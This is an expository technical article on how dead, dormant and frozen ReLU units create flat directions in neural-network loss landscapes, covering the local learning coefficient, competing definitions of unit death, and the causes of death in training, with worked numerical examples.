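# Dead and dormant neurons as a source of loss-landscape degeneracy

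## Background: ReLU units, flat directions and the local learning coefficient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. The function is made up of small parts called units, or neurons. After training, some units may be dead or dormant. A dead unit outputs zero on every input in the data, and a dormant unit responds so weakly compared with the rest of its layer that it usually contributes little. Small changes to a dead unit's weights do not change the network's error. Dead and dormant units are therefore one source of degeneracy, which means that the error stays flat along some directions in weight space, or rises more slowly than it would in an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum.

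Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed, deals with degenerate models, in which different weights can produce the same function. Neural networks are the prime example. The local learning coefficient measures the degeneracy around a trained network, and some researchers now use it to study what goes on inside networks.

### The ReLU unit and its gradient

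A unit multiplies each entry of its input x by an incoming weight, adds a bias b, and passes the sum z = w·x + b through an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit then sends its output onward through its outgoing weights a. A network with one hidden layer adds up the contributions of all its units, plus a constant c:

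f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

For convenience, we count the bias as an incoming weight, so a unit with ten inputs and three outputs has eleven incoming weights and three outgoing ones, fourteen in all. Deeper networks feed each layer's output into the next, but the algebra for each unit stays the same.

Training usually proceeds by gradient descent. For each example the algorithm works out how the loss ℓ, a measure of error, would respond to a small change in each weight, and it moves every weight a little way downhill. Write g for the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, and zᵢ for the sum that enters unit i. The chain rule gives

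∂ℓ/∂aᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) g

∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = (g·aᵢ) ReLU′(zᵢ) x

∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = (g·aᵢ) ReLU′(zᵢ)

where ReLU′, the slope of the activation function, is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. (At exactly zero the slope does not exist, and software conventionally uses 0.) Suppose zᵢ is negative. The outgoing weights get no gradient because the unit's output, which multiplies g in the first line, is zero. The incoming weights get none for a different reason: a small change in zᵢ leaves the output at zero, so the slope is zero. ReLU produces both effects at once. An activation function that levelled off at 1 instead of 0 would produce only the second.

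A unit that is off for one example can still have its weights updated, because gradient descent averages over many examples and the unit may be on for others. But if zᵢ is negative on all of them, every term in the average is zero, so gradient descent on the loss doesn't change any of the unit's weights.

### The loss landscape and its flat directions

The weights of a network form a list θ of d numbers, which is a point in d-dimensional space. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point θ is the loss L(θ). A flat direction at a point is one along which θ can move some distance without changing L.

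Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the relevant geometry is that of the population loss, the average over everything the data source could produce, not the loss on one finite dataset. The difference matters in practice for silent units, because a unit may be off on every training example and still fire on some rarer input. A direction that is exactly flat in the training loss then has a slight slope in the population loss.

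ReLU networks have some flat directions regardless of what they have learned. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this the positive-scaling symmetry. It gives each unit one flat direction, provided the unit's weights are not all zero, so parameter counts for ReLU networks commonly subtract one per unit. The fourteen weights above therefore amount to thirteen effective ones. This may not subtract enough, because some networks have additional, hidden symmetries, while others have only scaling and the reordering of units, as Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick point out in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. Murfet called the scaling symmetry boring. It makes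 a network's degeneracy easy to see, but because it is present almost everywhere, it doesn't help distinguish one solution from another.

The more interesting flat directions exist only at some points of the landscape. Levine (2026) gives a simple example in *Math for AI safety*. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can change freely. In terms of units, when a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the network's output.

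### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Counting flat directions would miss the cases where the loss does rise, but very slowly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from volume instead. Take a local minimum θ₀ and a small ball around it. Within the ball, collect every θ whose loss exceeds L(θ₀) by less than a tolerance ε, and call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks according to

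V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant C. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, the multiplicity, is often 1, and the logarithm then disappears. On a plot of log V against log ε, λ is the slope that the curve approaches at small ε. A low λ means that plenty of nearby weights remain almost as good as θ₀ even at a strict tolerance. Lau and colleagues also put it in terms of information: once the tolerance is small, halving it again costs about λ more bits to specify the weights.

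In an ordinary bowl, L is the sum of the squares of all d coordinates. The points where the loss is within ε of its minimum form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2, and each weight adds one half to the coefficient. If the bowl's curvature differs between directions, the ball becomes an ellipsoid, which changes the constant C but not the exponent.

Now suppose k of the coordinates drop out of the loss, so that L is a sum of only d − k squares and the bowl becomes a valley. The set where L is within ε of its minimum is still about √ε wide in the d − k directions that affect the loss, but it runs the full width of the ball in the other k. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^((d−k)/2), and λ = (d − k)/2. In Murfet's version, ten weights and eight squares give a coefficient of 4, instead of the 5 a full bowl would give. The same rule can hold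 when the valley floor curves. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses it in what it calls minimally singular cases, where λ is half the number of directions perpendicular to the flat set.

For the third case, take a single weight with L = θ⁴. The loss is below ε when |θ| is below ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A quartic direction therefore adds half as much to λ as a quadratic one, and a flat direction adds nothing. Cutting the tolerance ε by a factor of 10,000 narrows the range of a quadratic direction by a factor of 100 but that of a quartic direction by only 10. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives used in many older measures of flatness, cannot distinguish a quartic direction from a flat one, because the second derivative at the minimum is zero in both. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) states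 the general pattern that a direction along which the loss grows like the 2k-th power of the distance, where k now denotes the direction's order, contributes 1/(2k).

These contributions add up when the loss is a sum of separate terms, but not when it is a product, and networks routinely multiply incoming weights by outgoing ones. Levine works out the example L = a²b² on a square. The loss is zero along both axes, and the area where it is at most ε is of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Along the diagonal a = b = t, the same loss is t⁴, which by itself would give a coefficient of 1/4. The behaviour of the loss in one direction therefore need not determine the coefficient of the whole neighbourhood.

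Lau and colleagues prove that λ, as defined by volume, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. This is useful for ReLU networks because rescaling a unit is such a change. Rescaling therefore leaves λ unchanged, even though it can change Hessian-based measures of flatness without changing the network's function. Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent.

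### Free energy

The coefficient owes its standing to a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one θ. It starts from a prior φ(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, and after n examples it holds a posterior distribution that favours weights with a low average training loss Lₙ. The free energy of a neighbourhood B of θ₀ is

Fₙ(B) = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ

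with the integral taken over B. The lower the free energy, the larger the share of the posterior that sits in B. Watanabe's theorem, in the local form that Lau and colleagues use, says that for large n

Fₙ(B) ≈ n Lₙ(θ₀) + λ log n

up to terms of order log log n and smaller. The reason is that n examples can only resolve differences in loss of about 1/n, so the posterior weight around a minimum depends on the volume V(1/n), which is roughly n^(−λ). Of two minima with equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient has more volume at that resolution, and its share of the posterior grows as data accumulate.

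With 10,000 examples, lowering the coefficient by one half multiplies a minimum's posterior weight by about √10,000 = 100, ignoring constants. A rival minimum cancels this advantage if its training loss is lower by about 0.0005 per example, because the first term of the formula grows in proportion to n and the second only with log n. A Bayesian learner therefore favors a more complex solution, despite its higher coefficient, once there are enough data to show that it is more accurate.

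This theorem does not directly apply to the networks people train, for two reasons. First, the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, does not sample from a posterior. Levine describes it as a central open question whether the geometry predicts what gradient descent selects. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that gradient descent need not find the most probable weights, but regards the theory as a useful guide in practice. Second, the standard proofs require the model to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, and ReLU has a kink at zero. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, state that the conventional theory does not apply, and they use other methods to prove an upper bound on the free energy of the same form, a multiple of n plus a multiple of log n.

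The ReLU's kink at zero causes little trouble for much of what follows. On a finite dataset, a ReLU network's squared error is a polynomial in the weights as long as no unit switches on or off on any example. The usual volume calculation therefore applies around a minimum where no unit's input is exactly zero on any example.

### Structure, or units that do nothing

Beyond its role in a Bayesian formula, λ interests people who study the insides of neural networks because of the claim that a network's internal structure shows up in the geometry of its loss. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) puts forward the most ambitious form of this hypothesis, that the geometry encodes the internal structure of Turing machines, and possibly of neural networks, and that one may be able to recover that structure from data. There is some empirical evidence. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development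 of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used the coefficient to divide the training of a language model into discrete stages, and connected the stages to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. Murfet told Filan that he believed in the changes in the estimated coefficient more than in its absolute values, which are most likely wrong for networks of this kind.

Because λ is a single number, we can't tell from it where the flatness came from. Lau and colleagues give an extreme example, a model with one weight, w, that blends the identity function and a random lookup table in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. The coefficient is 1/2 when the identity is the right answer, but only 1/16 when the lookup table is, because the blend hardly changes as w moves away from zero. The far more complicated function therefore has the far lower coefficient, purely because of how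 the weight enters the formula. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, and they suspect that the weights of a real network behave more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

Idle units raise the same worry without a contrived example. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a unit can be removed without changing the function if its outgoing weights are all zero, or if its incoming weights and bias are all zero. If two networks have the same size and loss but one has a lower local learning coefficient, that network may have found a simpler way to do the task, or it may do the task in much the same way as the other with some of its units switched off. The lower coefficient is correct as a measure of volume in both cases, but it indicates a difference in how the network computes its answer only in the first.

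## What counts as a dead, dormant or frozen unit

How much of a network's degeneracy comes from idle units depends on which units count as idle. Researchers define "dead" differently, with some looking at a unit's output and others at the gradient that reaches its weights. The definition matters for the loss landscape because all the weights of a unit stuck at zero can change slightly without changing the loss, while only the incoming weights can if the unit is stuck at another value.

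### Zero output, and on which inputs

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, call a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. They wanted to remove such units during training, so it mattered whether a unit would become active again. But the shape of the loss around a given set of weights does not depend on how training reached them. For questions about the landscape, we therefore call a ReLU unit dead relative to a dataset or input distribution if it outputs zero on every input from it.

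If every training photograph was taken by day, a unit may output zero on all of them but still respond to headlights in photographs taken at night. That unit is dead relative to the training set but not relative to photographs in general. Under the strictest definition, a dead unit outputs zero on the whole support of the distribution, meaning every input the distribution can produce.

Whether a unit can meet that demand depends on the inputs. Take a ReLU unit in the first layer with incoming weights w, not all zero, and bias b, and suppose the input can be any vector at all, as it can with Gaussian data. Feed the unit the input x = t·w for some number t. Then

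z = w·x + b = t‖w‖² + b

which is positive as soon as t exceeds −b/‖w‖². However negative the bias, the unit fires somewhere, so it isn't dead on the support.

A unit can be dead when its inputs are bounded. If every entry of x lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values often do, z is at most b plus the sum of the positive weights. A unit with two incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −3 never has z above −1, so it is dead. The input (2, 2) would switch it on, but the distribution contains no such input.

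Deeper layers differ because their inputs are the outputs of other units. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a second-layer ReLU unit with no positive incoming weights and a bias of zero or less outputs zero for every network input.

A unit that is alive on the input distribution can still be dead on a dataset drawn from it, because it may fire very rarely. For example, a unit with a single standard normal input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −6 fires on about one in a billion inputs, so a dataset of a million examples has roughly a 0.1% chance of containing even one that activates it.

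### Small output

Exact zeros are rare with activation functions other than ReLU, so Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also use a looser test, ε-inactivity, which requires a unit's activations to stay below a threshold ε in absolute value. They set ε to 0.01 when they counted dead units in an image classifier under several activation functions. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, instead allow a dead unit to be active on a few inputs. In their measurements, a unit is dead if its output is below 10⁻⁷ in absolute value on more than 95% of the samples. A unit that responds strongly to 4% of inputs and outputs zero on the rest is therefore dead by their test but not ε-inactive.

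The best-known measure compares each unit with its neighbours. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that learn by trial and error, and gave each unit i in a layer of H units the score

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / ( (1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)| )

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's activation on input x and E is the average over inputs. The numerator is the unit's average absolute activation, and the denominator is the average of that quantity over the layer. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at or below the threshold τ.

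By Sokar and colleagues' formula, the scores in a layer average 1, so they sum to H, the number of units, and not to 1 as the paper states. The difference changes what a threshold means. With an average of 1, a threshold of 0.1, which is one of those they used, picks out the units whose activation is at most a tenth of the layer's average, and that is a sensible criterion. If the scores summed to 1, at most nine units in their agents' 512-unit layer could exceed 0.1, and at least 503 would count as dormant in any network.

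Suppose a layer has four units with average activations 0, 0.02, 1 and 3. Dividing each by the layer's average of 1.005 gives scores of 0, 0.0199, 0.995 and 2.985. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of τ = 0, 0.025 and 0.1 in different experiments. Only the first unit is dormant at τ = 0, while the first two are dormant at both 0.025 and 0.1.

A ReLU unit is dormant at τ = 0 exactly when it is dead on the inputs used to compute the average. At any higher threshold, dormancy depends partly on the rest of the layer. If the most active unit in the example fell from 3 to 1 and the other units stayed the same, the score of the 0.02 unit would rise to about 0.04, so it would no longer be dormant at τ = 0.025.

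A unit can also leave the dormant class without any change in the network's function, because of the scaling symmetry. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of the unit with average activation 0.02 by 50, and dividing its outgoing weights by 50, raises its average activation to 1 and its score to 0.8. Rescaling can also change whether a unit is ε-inactive, but not whether it is dead, because a dead unit's activation stays at zero. Since rescaling doesn't affect the local learning coefficient, a count of dormant units at a positive threshold can't by itself determine the coefficient.

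### Zero gradient

If we replace ReLU with a general activation function f, the gradient on a unit's incoming weights becomes (g·a) f′(z) x. Joudaki and colleagues call a unit frozen if the slope f′(z) is zero on all the inputs the network encounters. The gradient on its incoming weights is then zero on every batch, whatever the targets. Their examples are a ReLU with a large negative bias and a tanh unit (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1) with very large incoming weights.

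For ReLU units, dead and frozen mean the same thing under the usual convention that the slope at zero is 0. For other activation functions the two can differ, and usage of the terms varies. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) calls a unit dead if it passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. By that definition, a tanh unit stuck at 1 is dead even though its output is at its maximum.

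### Five cases that separate the definitions

The table applies the definitions to five units, all in some sense rare, stuck or superfluous. They are ReLU units unless marked otherwise, and the dormancy threshold is 0.025.

| Unit | Dead | Dormant | Frozen | Can one remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on one rare but decisive input | no | yes | no | no |
| tanh unit stuck at 1 | no | no | yes | yes, if the next layer's biases absorb its constant signal |
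| Active, but with zero outgoing weights | no | no | no | yes |
| One of two identical active units | no | no | no | yes, if its twin takes over its outgoing weights |
| Silent on training data, active on new data | on the training data | on the training data | on the training data | only as far as the training data go |

Suppose the rarely firing unit in the first row outputs 5 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest, in a layer where the average activation is 1. Its score is 0.0005, far below the threshold. But if its outgoing weight is 2, it shifts the network's output by 10 on that one input, which may be the one that matters. Sokar and colleagues say that units with low activation could in theory affect what a network computes, but expect them to have less effect than highly active units. This expectation is reasonable on average but can be badly wrong for a single unit, and some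 units fire rarely because the task requires it.

Sampling makes this unit even easier to misjudge. Sokar and colleagues computed their scores on batches of 64 examples in most experiments, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues by default checked 512 training examples (2,048 for the larger ImageNet dataset) instead of all of them. A random batch of 64 would contain the decisive input less than 1% of the time, and a batch of 512 about 5%, so the unit would look dead in most checks. Sokar and colleagues found that the percentage of dormant units was about the same for batches of 32 to 1,024, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that their sample of 512 tracked the number of dead units well enough for pruning. But those tests compared totals, which can be nearly right even when a few important units are misclassified.

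A tanh unit stuck at 1 is an example of the opposite error. No tanh output exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the layer's average absolute activation cannot exceed 1 either, and the stuck unit has a dormancy score of at least 1. It is among the most active units in its layer by this measure, but it carries no information about the input and acts as an extra bias for the next layer. Its outgoing weights still receive a gradient and learn. The slope of tanh never reaches exactly zero, but at z = 10 it is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1.

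When a unit's outgoing weights are zero, the gradient on its incoming weights is also zero, this time because the factor g·a is zero. The unit isn't frozen, though, because the gradient on its outgoing weights is its output times g, which is generally not zero. A single training step can therefore make the outgoing weights nonzero, and the incoming weights then start to learn too. Sokar and colleagues' method for reviving dormant units deliberately puts them in this state by giving them fresh incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero.

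A measure that includes outgoing weights would show that this unit contributes nothing for now. Joudaki and colleagues describe one from an existing method called continual backpropagation. It multiplies the size of a unit's activation by the average size of its outgoing weights. Rescaling does not change the result, since a factor of 50 on the activation cancels a factor of 1/50 on the weights. When Sokar and colleagues used this measure instead of their own score to choose which units to reset, the results were similar.

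None of these measures detects identical units. If two units share the same incoming weights and bias, the network's output depends on their outgoing weights only through the sum a₁ + a₂. When a₂ = −a₁, the pair contributes nothing, yet each unit is active, receives gradients and has sizeable outgoing weights. Such redundancy can only be found by comparing units with each other. Joudaki and colleagues count two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations across the samples is above 0.95, which also includes units whose outputs are proportional but not equal. Duplicates are a separate source of flat directions from dead units.

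### GELU, SwiGLU and convolutional filters

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions, which leave hardly any unit exactly dead. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At z = −5 its output is about −1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and its slope about −7 × 10⁻⁶. A unit whose z is always −5 is therefore ε-inactive at 0.01 but does not meet the 10⁻⁷ cut-off of Joudaki and colleagues. Swish, which multiplies z by the logistic function of z, approaches zero more slowly. At z = −5 its output is still about −0.03, so a Swish unit would not meet even the 0.01 threshold. For these functions "dead" means below some threshold, which has to be stated.

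Leaky ReLU replaces the flat part of ReLU with a gentle slope, so no unit can be frozen. A leaky unit whose input is always negative multiplies that input by a small coefficient. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call such units almost dead and postulate that they contribute little to the predictions. They removed these units and still got good trade-offs between accuracy and size. However, almost dead units still pass on a weak linear signal, so changing their weights changes the output.

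SwiGLU, common in language models, complicates matters because each of its units has two sets of incoming weights. Its output is

h = Swish(u·x) · (v·x)

with gate weights u and value weights v. If v is zero, the unit outputs zero on every possible input. Yet it isn't frozen, since the gradient on v is (g·a) Swish(u·x) x, which is usually not zero. With ReLU, permanent silence implies a zero gradient. With SwiGLU it does not, and one has to check the gate and the value separately.

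In a convolutional network, the counterpart of a unit is a filter, a small set of weights applied at every position of an image to produce a map of activations. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues treat a filter as inactive if its map, after the activation function, sums to zero on every training image. ReLU outputs are never negative, so with ReLU the sum is zero only if the filter outputs zero at every position. With GELU or Leaky ReLU, positive and negative entries could cancel, so one should sum absolute values instead. The condition is harder to meet than for an ordinary unit, because a filter has to output zero at every position of every image, or about ten million times for 10,000 images with maps of 32 by 32 positions.

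### Scoring units by their gradient

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that these complications make activation the wrong thing to measure. Besides the choice of activation function, they point to normalisation layers, which rescale units' outputs across a whole layer, and to networks with several branches, where the activation after the branches merge does not show what each unit contributed. Their alternative, GraMa, keeps the form of the dormancy score and replaces the activation with the size of a gradient:

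Gᵢ = E|∂L/∂hᵢ| / (the layer's average of the same quantity)

A unit is inactive if its gradient score Gᵢ is at or below a threshold. Liu and colleagues also state a theorem that, in a plain ReLU network, any unit with a dormancy score of zero has a gradient score of zero.

The formula as written does not quite support the theorem. It takes the gradient with respect to the unit's output hᵢ, which in a network with one hidden layer is g·aᵢ. This leaves out the unit's own slope, so a dead unit with ordinary outgoing weights would get an ordinary score. The proof, however, includes the derivative of the ReLU, which makes the gradient vanish. The theorem therefore holds if the gradient is measured at z, before the activation function, or on the incoming weights. That reading also fits the purpose of the score, which is to find units that have stopped learning. Even then, the theorem covers only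 scores of exactly zero and does not hold in reverse, since the tanh unit stuck at 1 has a gradient score of zero but a high dormancy score.

Liu and colleagues ranked the units of one reinforcement-learning network by activation and by gradient. They found that resetting units based on activation missed many with small gradients and affected many with large ones. This evidence is partly circular, because it uses the gradient measure to judge which resets were mistakes. As a more independent check, they removed the units that each measure marked as inactive. Removing those with low gradient scores harmed performance less, though they tested this on only one task, with four runs.

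The gradient score has another limitation for studying the loss landscape, because it depends on the loss as well as the unit. If a network fits every training example perfectly under squared error, g is zero for every example. All gradients then vanish, for active and dead units alike, and the score becomes zero divided by zero. The slope f′(z) avoids this problem because it depends only on the unit's input. At a minimum, where the local learning coefficient applies, the slope still distinguishes a frozen unit from one whose gradient is zero only because the loss is minimized.

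## How units die and why they stay dead

Random initialisation can leave a ReLU unit dead before training begins. A unit can also die during training because of a single large step, noise in minibatch gradients, or regularisation that penalises large weights. A dead unit gets no gradient from the loss, so it stays dead unless something else changes its weighted sum z.

### Dead at initialisation

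Initial weights are usually drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, so on any one input z is as likely to be negative as positive. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) proves that a final layer of N ReLU units, initialised this way, outputs only zeros on a given input with probability (1/2)^N. A layer that outputs only zeros passes on no information about the input, so the risk of the whole network collapsing grows with depth. For L layers of N units each, the paper gives an upper bound of 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^L on the probability of collapse. With 100 layers of 10 units the bound is about 9%, and with 100 layers of 64 units it is negligible.

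A unit is dead only if z is negative on the whole dataset. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) treats this geometrically. When the biases start at zero, as they usually do, the inputs that silence an entire layer typically form a convex cone with its tip at the origin. For one unit, the silencing inputs fill a half-space, and the unit is dead if all the data lie inside it. Data centred on zero rarely do, because if x lies inside, −x lies outside. Pixel values and the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, which makes death more likely. A unit with d such inputs is dead if all its weights are negative, which happens with probability 2^−d, or one in four for two inputs and about one in a thousand for ten. If the data all point in nearly the same direction, the probability of death approaches one half, however many inputs there are.

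Initialisation also affects how close a live unit starts to the boundary. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained the convolutional image classifier ResNet-18 at several widths on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and found that a larger fraction of units died in the wider networks. They attribute this partly to the standard practice of giving wider layers smaller initial weights, which starts each unit closer to the boundary.

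Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a single ReLU unit trained by a variant of backpropagation and concluded that it can start dying whatever its initial weights. In their CIFAR-10 simulations with two convolutional architectures, units in layers without skip connections (links that carry a signal past a layer) generally ended up active less than half the time, and this proportion tended to be lower in layers nearer the output.

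### One step too far

Take a unit with a single input x between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1. Its z runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so it is active on every input. Now suppose that a training step uses an example with x = 0.5, and that the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output is 2. The gradient is then 1 for the weight and 2 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step gives

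w = 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0

b = 0.1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.9

so z is −0.9 for every x. The unit was active everywhere before the step and is now silent everywhere. Its next gradient is zero, and so are all those after it.

The step went in a sensible direction, since slightly reducing the unit's output would have lowered the loss, but it was too long. Any learning rate of 0.2 or more kills the unit in this one step. At 0.19, the step leaves a weight of 0.31 and a bias of −0.28, so the unit still fires for x above about 0.90.

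That remaining activity is enough for the unit to recover. If the next example has x = 0.95 and the derivative is now −1, the weight rises to about 0.49 and the bias to −0.09, and the unit is active again for all x above about 0.18. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) includes a similar lemma for a setting with two data points, in which a unit that is off on both points stays dead, but one that is still on for either point can later switch back on for the other.

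Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, can carry a unit much further into the dead region. With the common decay factor of 0.9, the weight and bias in the example keep changing after the gradient has vanished, and settle at −4.5 and −9.9.

### Noise that reaches only live units

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step adds some noise to a live unit's weights. A dead unit's gradient is zero on every example, and therefore on every batch, so its weights receive no such noise. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues argue that this asymmetry traps units in the dead region, because noise can push a live unit in but cannot push a dead one out. They compare the effect to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper in physics who sorts molecules by choosing which to let through a door.

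In their simplest model, a single number w performs a random walk and stops for good when it reaches zero. If it starts at w₀ and the learning rate is η, the probability that it is still moving at time t is

P(alive at t) = erf( w₀ / √(2ηt) )

where erf is the error function from statistics. When ηt equals w₀², 68% of such walks are still alive. After four times as long 38% are, and after a hundred times as long only 8%. Every walk stops eventually, and it tends to stop sooner if it starts near zero or the learning rate is high.

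Real networks do not lose all their units. In the ResNet-18 runs, the number of dead units rose sharply early in training, fluctuated a little and then levelled off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues explain that a network large enough to fit all its training data ends up with almost no gradient, so there is no noise to kill more units.

Those runs used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. A significant fraction of the network's 3,904 convolutional filters died, especially at high learning rates. Filters also died with activation functions other than ReLU. In further runs, more units died when the learning rate was higher, the batch was smaller, or Gaussian noise was added to the weights of live units only. The learning-rate result is ambiguous because longer steps also cause more overshooting. The batch-size result is better evidence for the role of noise, since a smaller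 batch adds noise without lengthening the average step.

In a more direct test, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used 10,000 MNIST images and a small network with layers of 100, 300 and 10 units. To isolate the noise, they updated the weights using only the difference between the gradient on a single example and the gradient over the full training set. These updates contain no systematic push towards a lower loss, yet about as many units died as under ordinary SGD. Far fewer died when they used Gaussian noise instead.

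SGD noise differs from Gaussian noise in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the asymmetry is responsible. But they also tested two versions of Gaussian noise that differed only in whether dead units received it. Dead units piled up when only live units received noise, and many fewer accumulated when all units did, because the noise also revived some. This strongly supports the explanation, although the evidence comes from three runs per setting on one small network.

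Adam killed more units than SGD with momentum. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suggest that the units at risk have very small gradients, and that Adam turns these into large random steps. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Suppose a weight has had almost no gradient for a long time and then receives one of size g. With the decay rates they quote, 0.9 and 0.99, the first average becomes 0.1g and the second 0.01g², whose square root is also 0.1g. The ratio is 1, so the weight moves by the full learning rate however small g is.

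### Regularisation

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also found more dead units under stronger regularisation, whether they penalised the squares of the weights (L2) or their absolute values (Lasso). Both penalties pull weights towards zero, which brings z closer to the boundary.

The effect is easiest to see with batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 applies before its activation functions. It shifts and rescales each filter's z to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the batch, then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. Suppose the standardised values run from −3 to 3 and β is −0.2. With γ = 0.5, the largest input to the ReLU is 1.3. If a penalty shrinks γ below about 0.067, the largest input becomes negative and the filter is dead. If β were 0.2 instead, shrinking γ to zero would make the filter output 0.2 everywhere, so it would be constant but not dead. Dufort-Labbé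 and colleagues use the first case to prune networks, penalising γ but allowing β to be negative.

Batch normalisation therefore does not rule out death, although Joudaki and colleagues found that batch and layer normalisation generally helped to prevent it by keeping z in the range where units respond. They also propose another cause of death. For normally distributed inputs, a more negative bias makes the outputs of different ReLU units less correlated, but it also makes each unit fire less often. If training favours distinct features, it should therefore push units towards never firing. Their calculations establish the trade-off, but not that training actually exerts this pressure. In their experiments with a sequence of changing tasks, dead or duplicate units became more common as feature diversity fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure for diversity caused the deaths.

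### Noise is not the same cause as volume

The Bayesian theory suggests a different reason to expect idle units. A posterior distribution favours regions with a large volume of good weights, and an idle unit leaves some weights free to vary. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that the minima of a simple function take up more total volume, because the function needs few units and a wide network can arrange the spare ones in many ways. They describe their result as being about which minima exist, and do not claim to prove which ones gradient descent finds.

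Deaths from asymmetric noise do not depend on volume in this way. The data, model and prior determine the posterior, so it doesn't change with batch size or optimiser, but the number of dead units in the ResNet-18 runs varied with both. Gaussian noise on all units is closer to how a posterior sampler moves, because it crosses the boundary in both directions, and on MNIST it left far fewer dead units than SGD noise did. Volume may still contribute, but it can't account for that difference.

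Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, develop the noise-based account into a general theory of why SGD ends up in simpler networks. They study invariant sets, which are regions of weight space that SGD cannot leave once it enters. In one kind, all the incoming and outgoing weights of some unit are zero, and in another, two units in a layer are identical. The first kind exists for any activation function that is zero at zero, including ReLU, tanh, GELU and Swish. Units can therefore vanish even in networks whose activation functions have no flat region.

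Near such a set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it, so each step roughly multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. In a typical run the distance shrinks, even though the average factor is 1.05, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.8. After 100 steps, it is about 0.00001 of its starting value. The average over all runs grows only because of a few runs that draw 1.6 far more often than 0.5. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use a similar model to make the same point.

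For a single weight θ with an invariant set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts nearby weights if

L″(0) + ½ D″(0) > 0

and does not if the sum is negative. Here L″ is the curvature of the loss, and D is a measure of the noise that is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If L″(0) is −0.2, zero is a local maximum of the loss, and gradient descent without noise would move away from it. With D″(0) = 0.5 the sum is 0.05, so SGD moves towards it anyway. Doubling the batch size halves D″(0), the sum becomes −0.075, and the attraction disappears.

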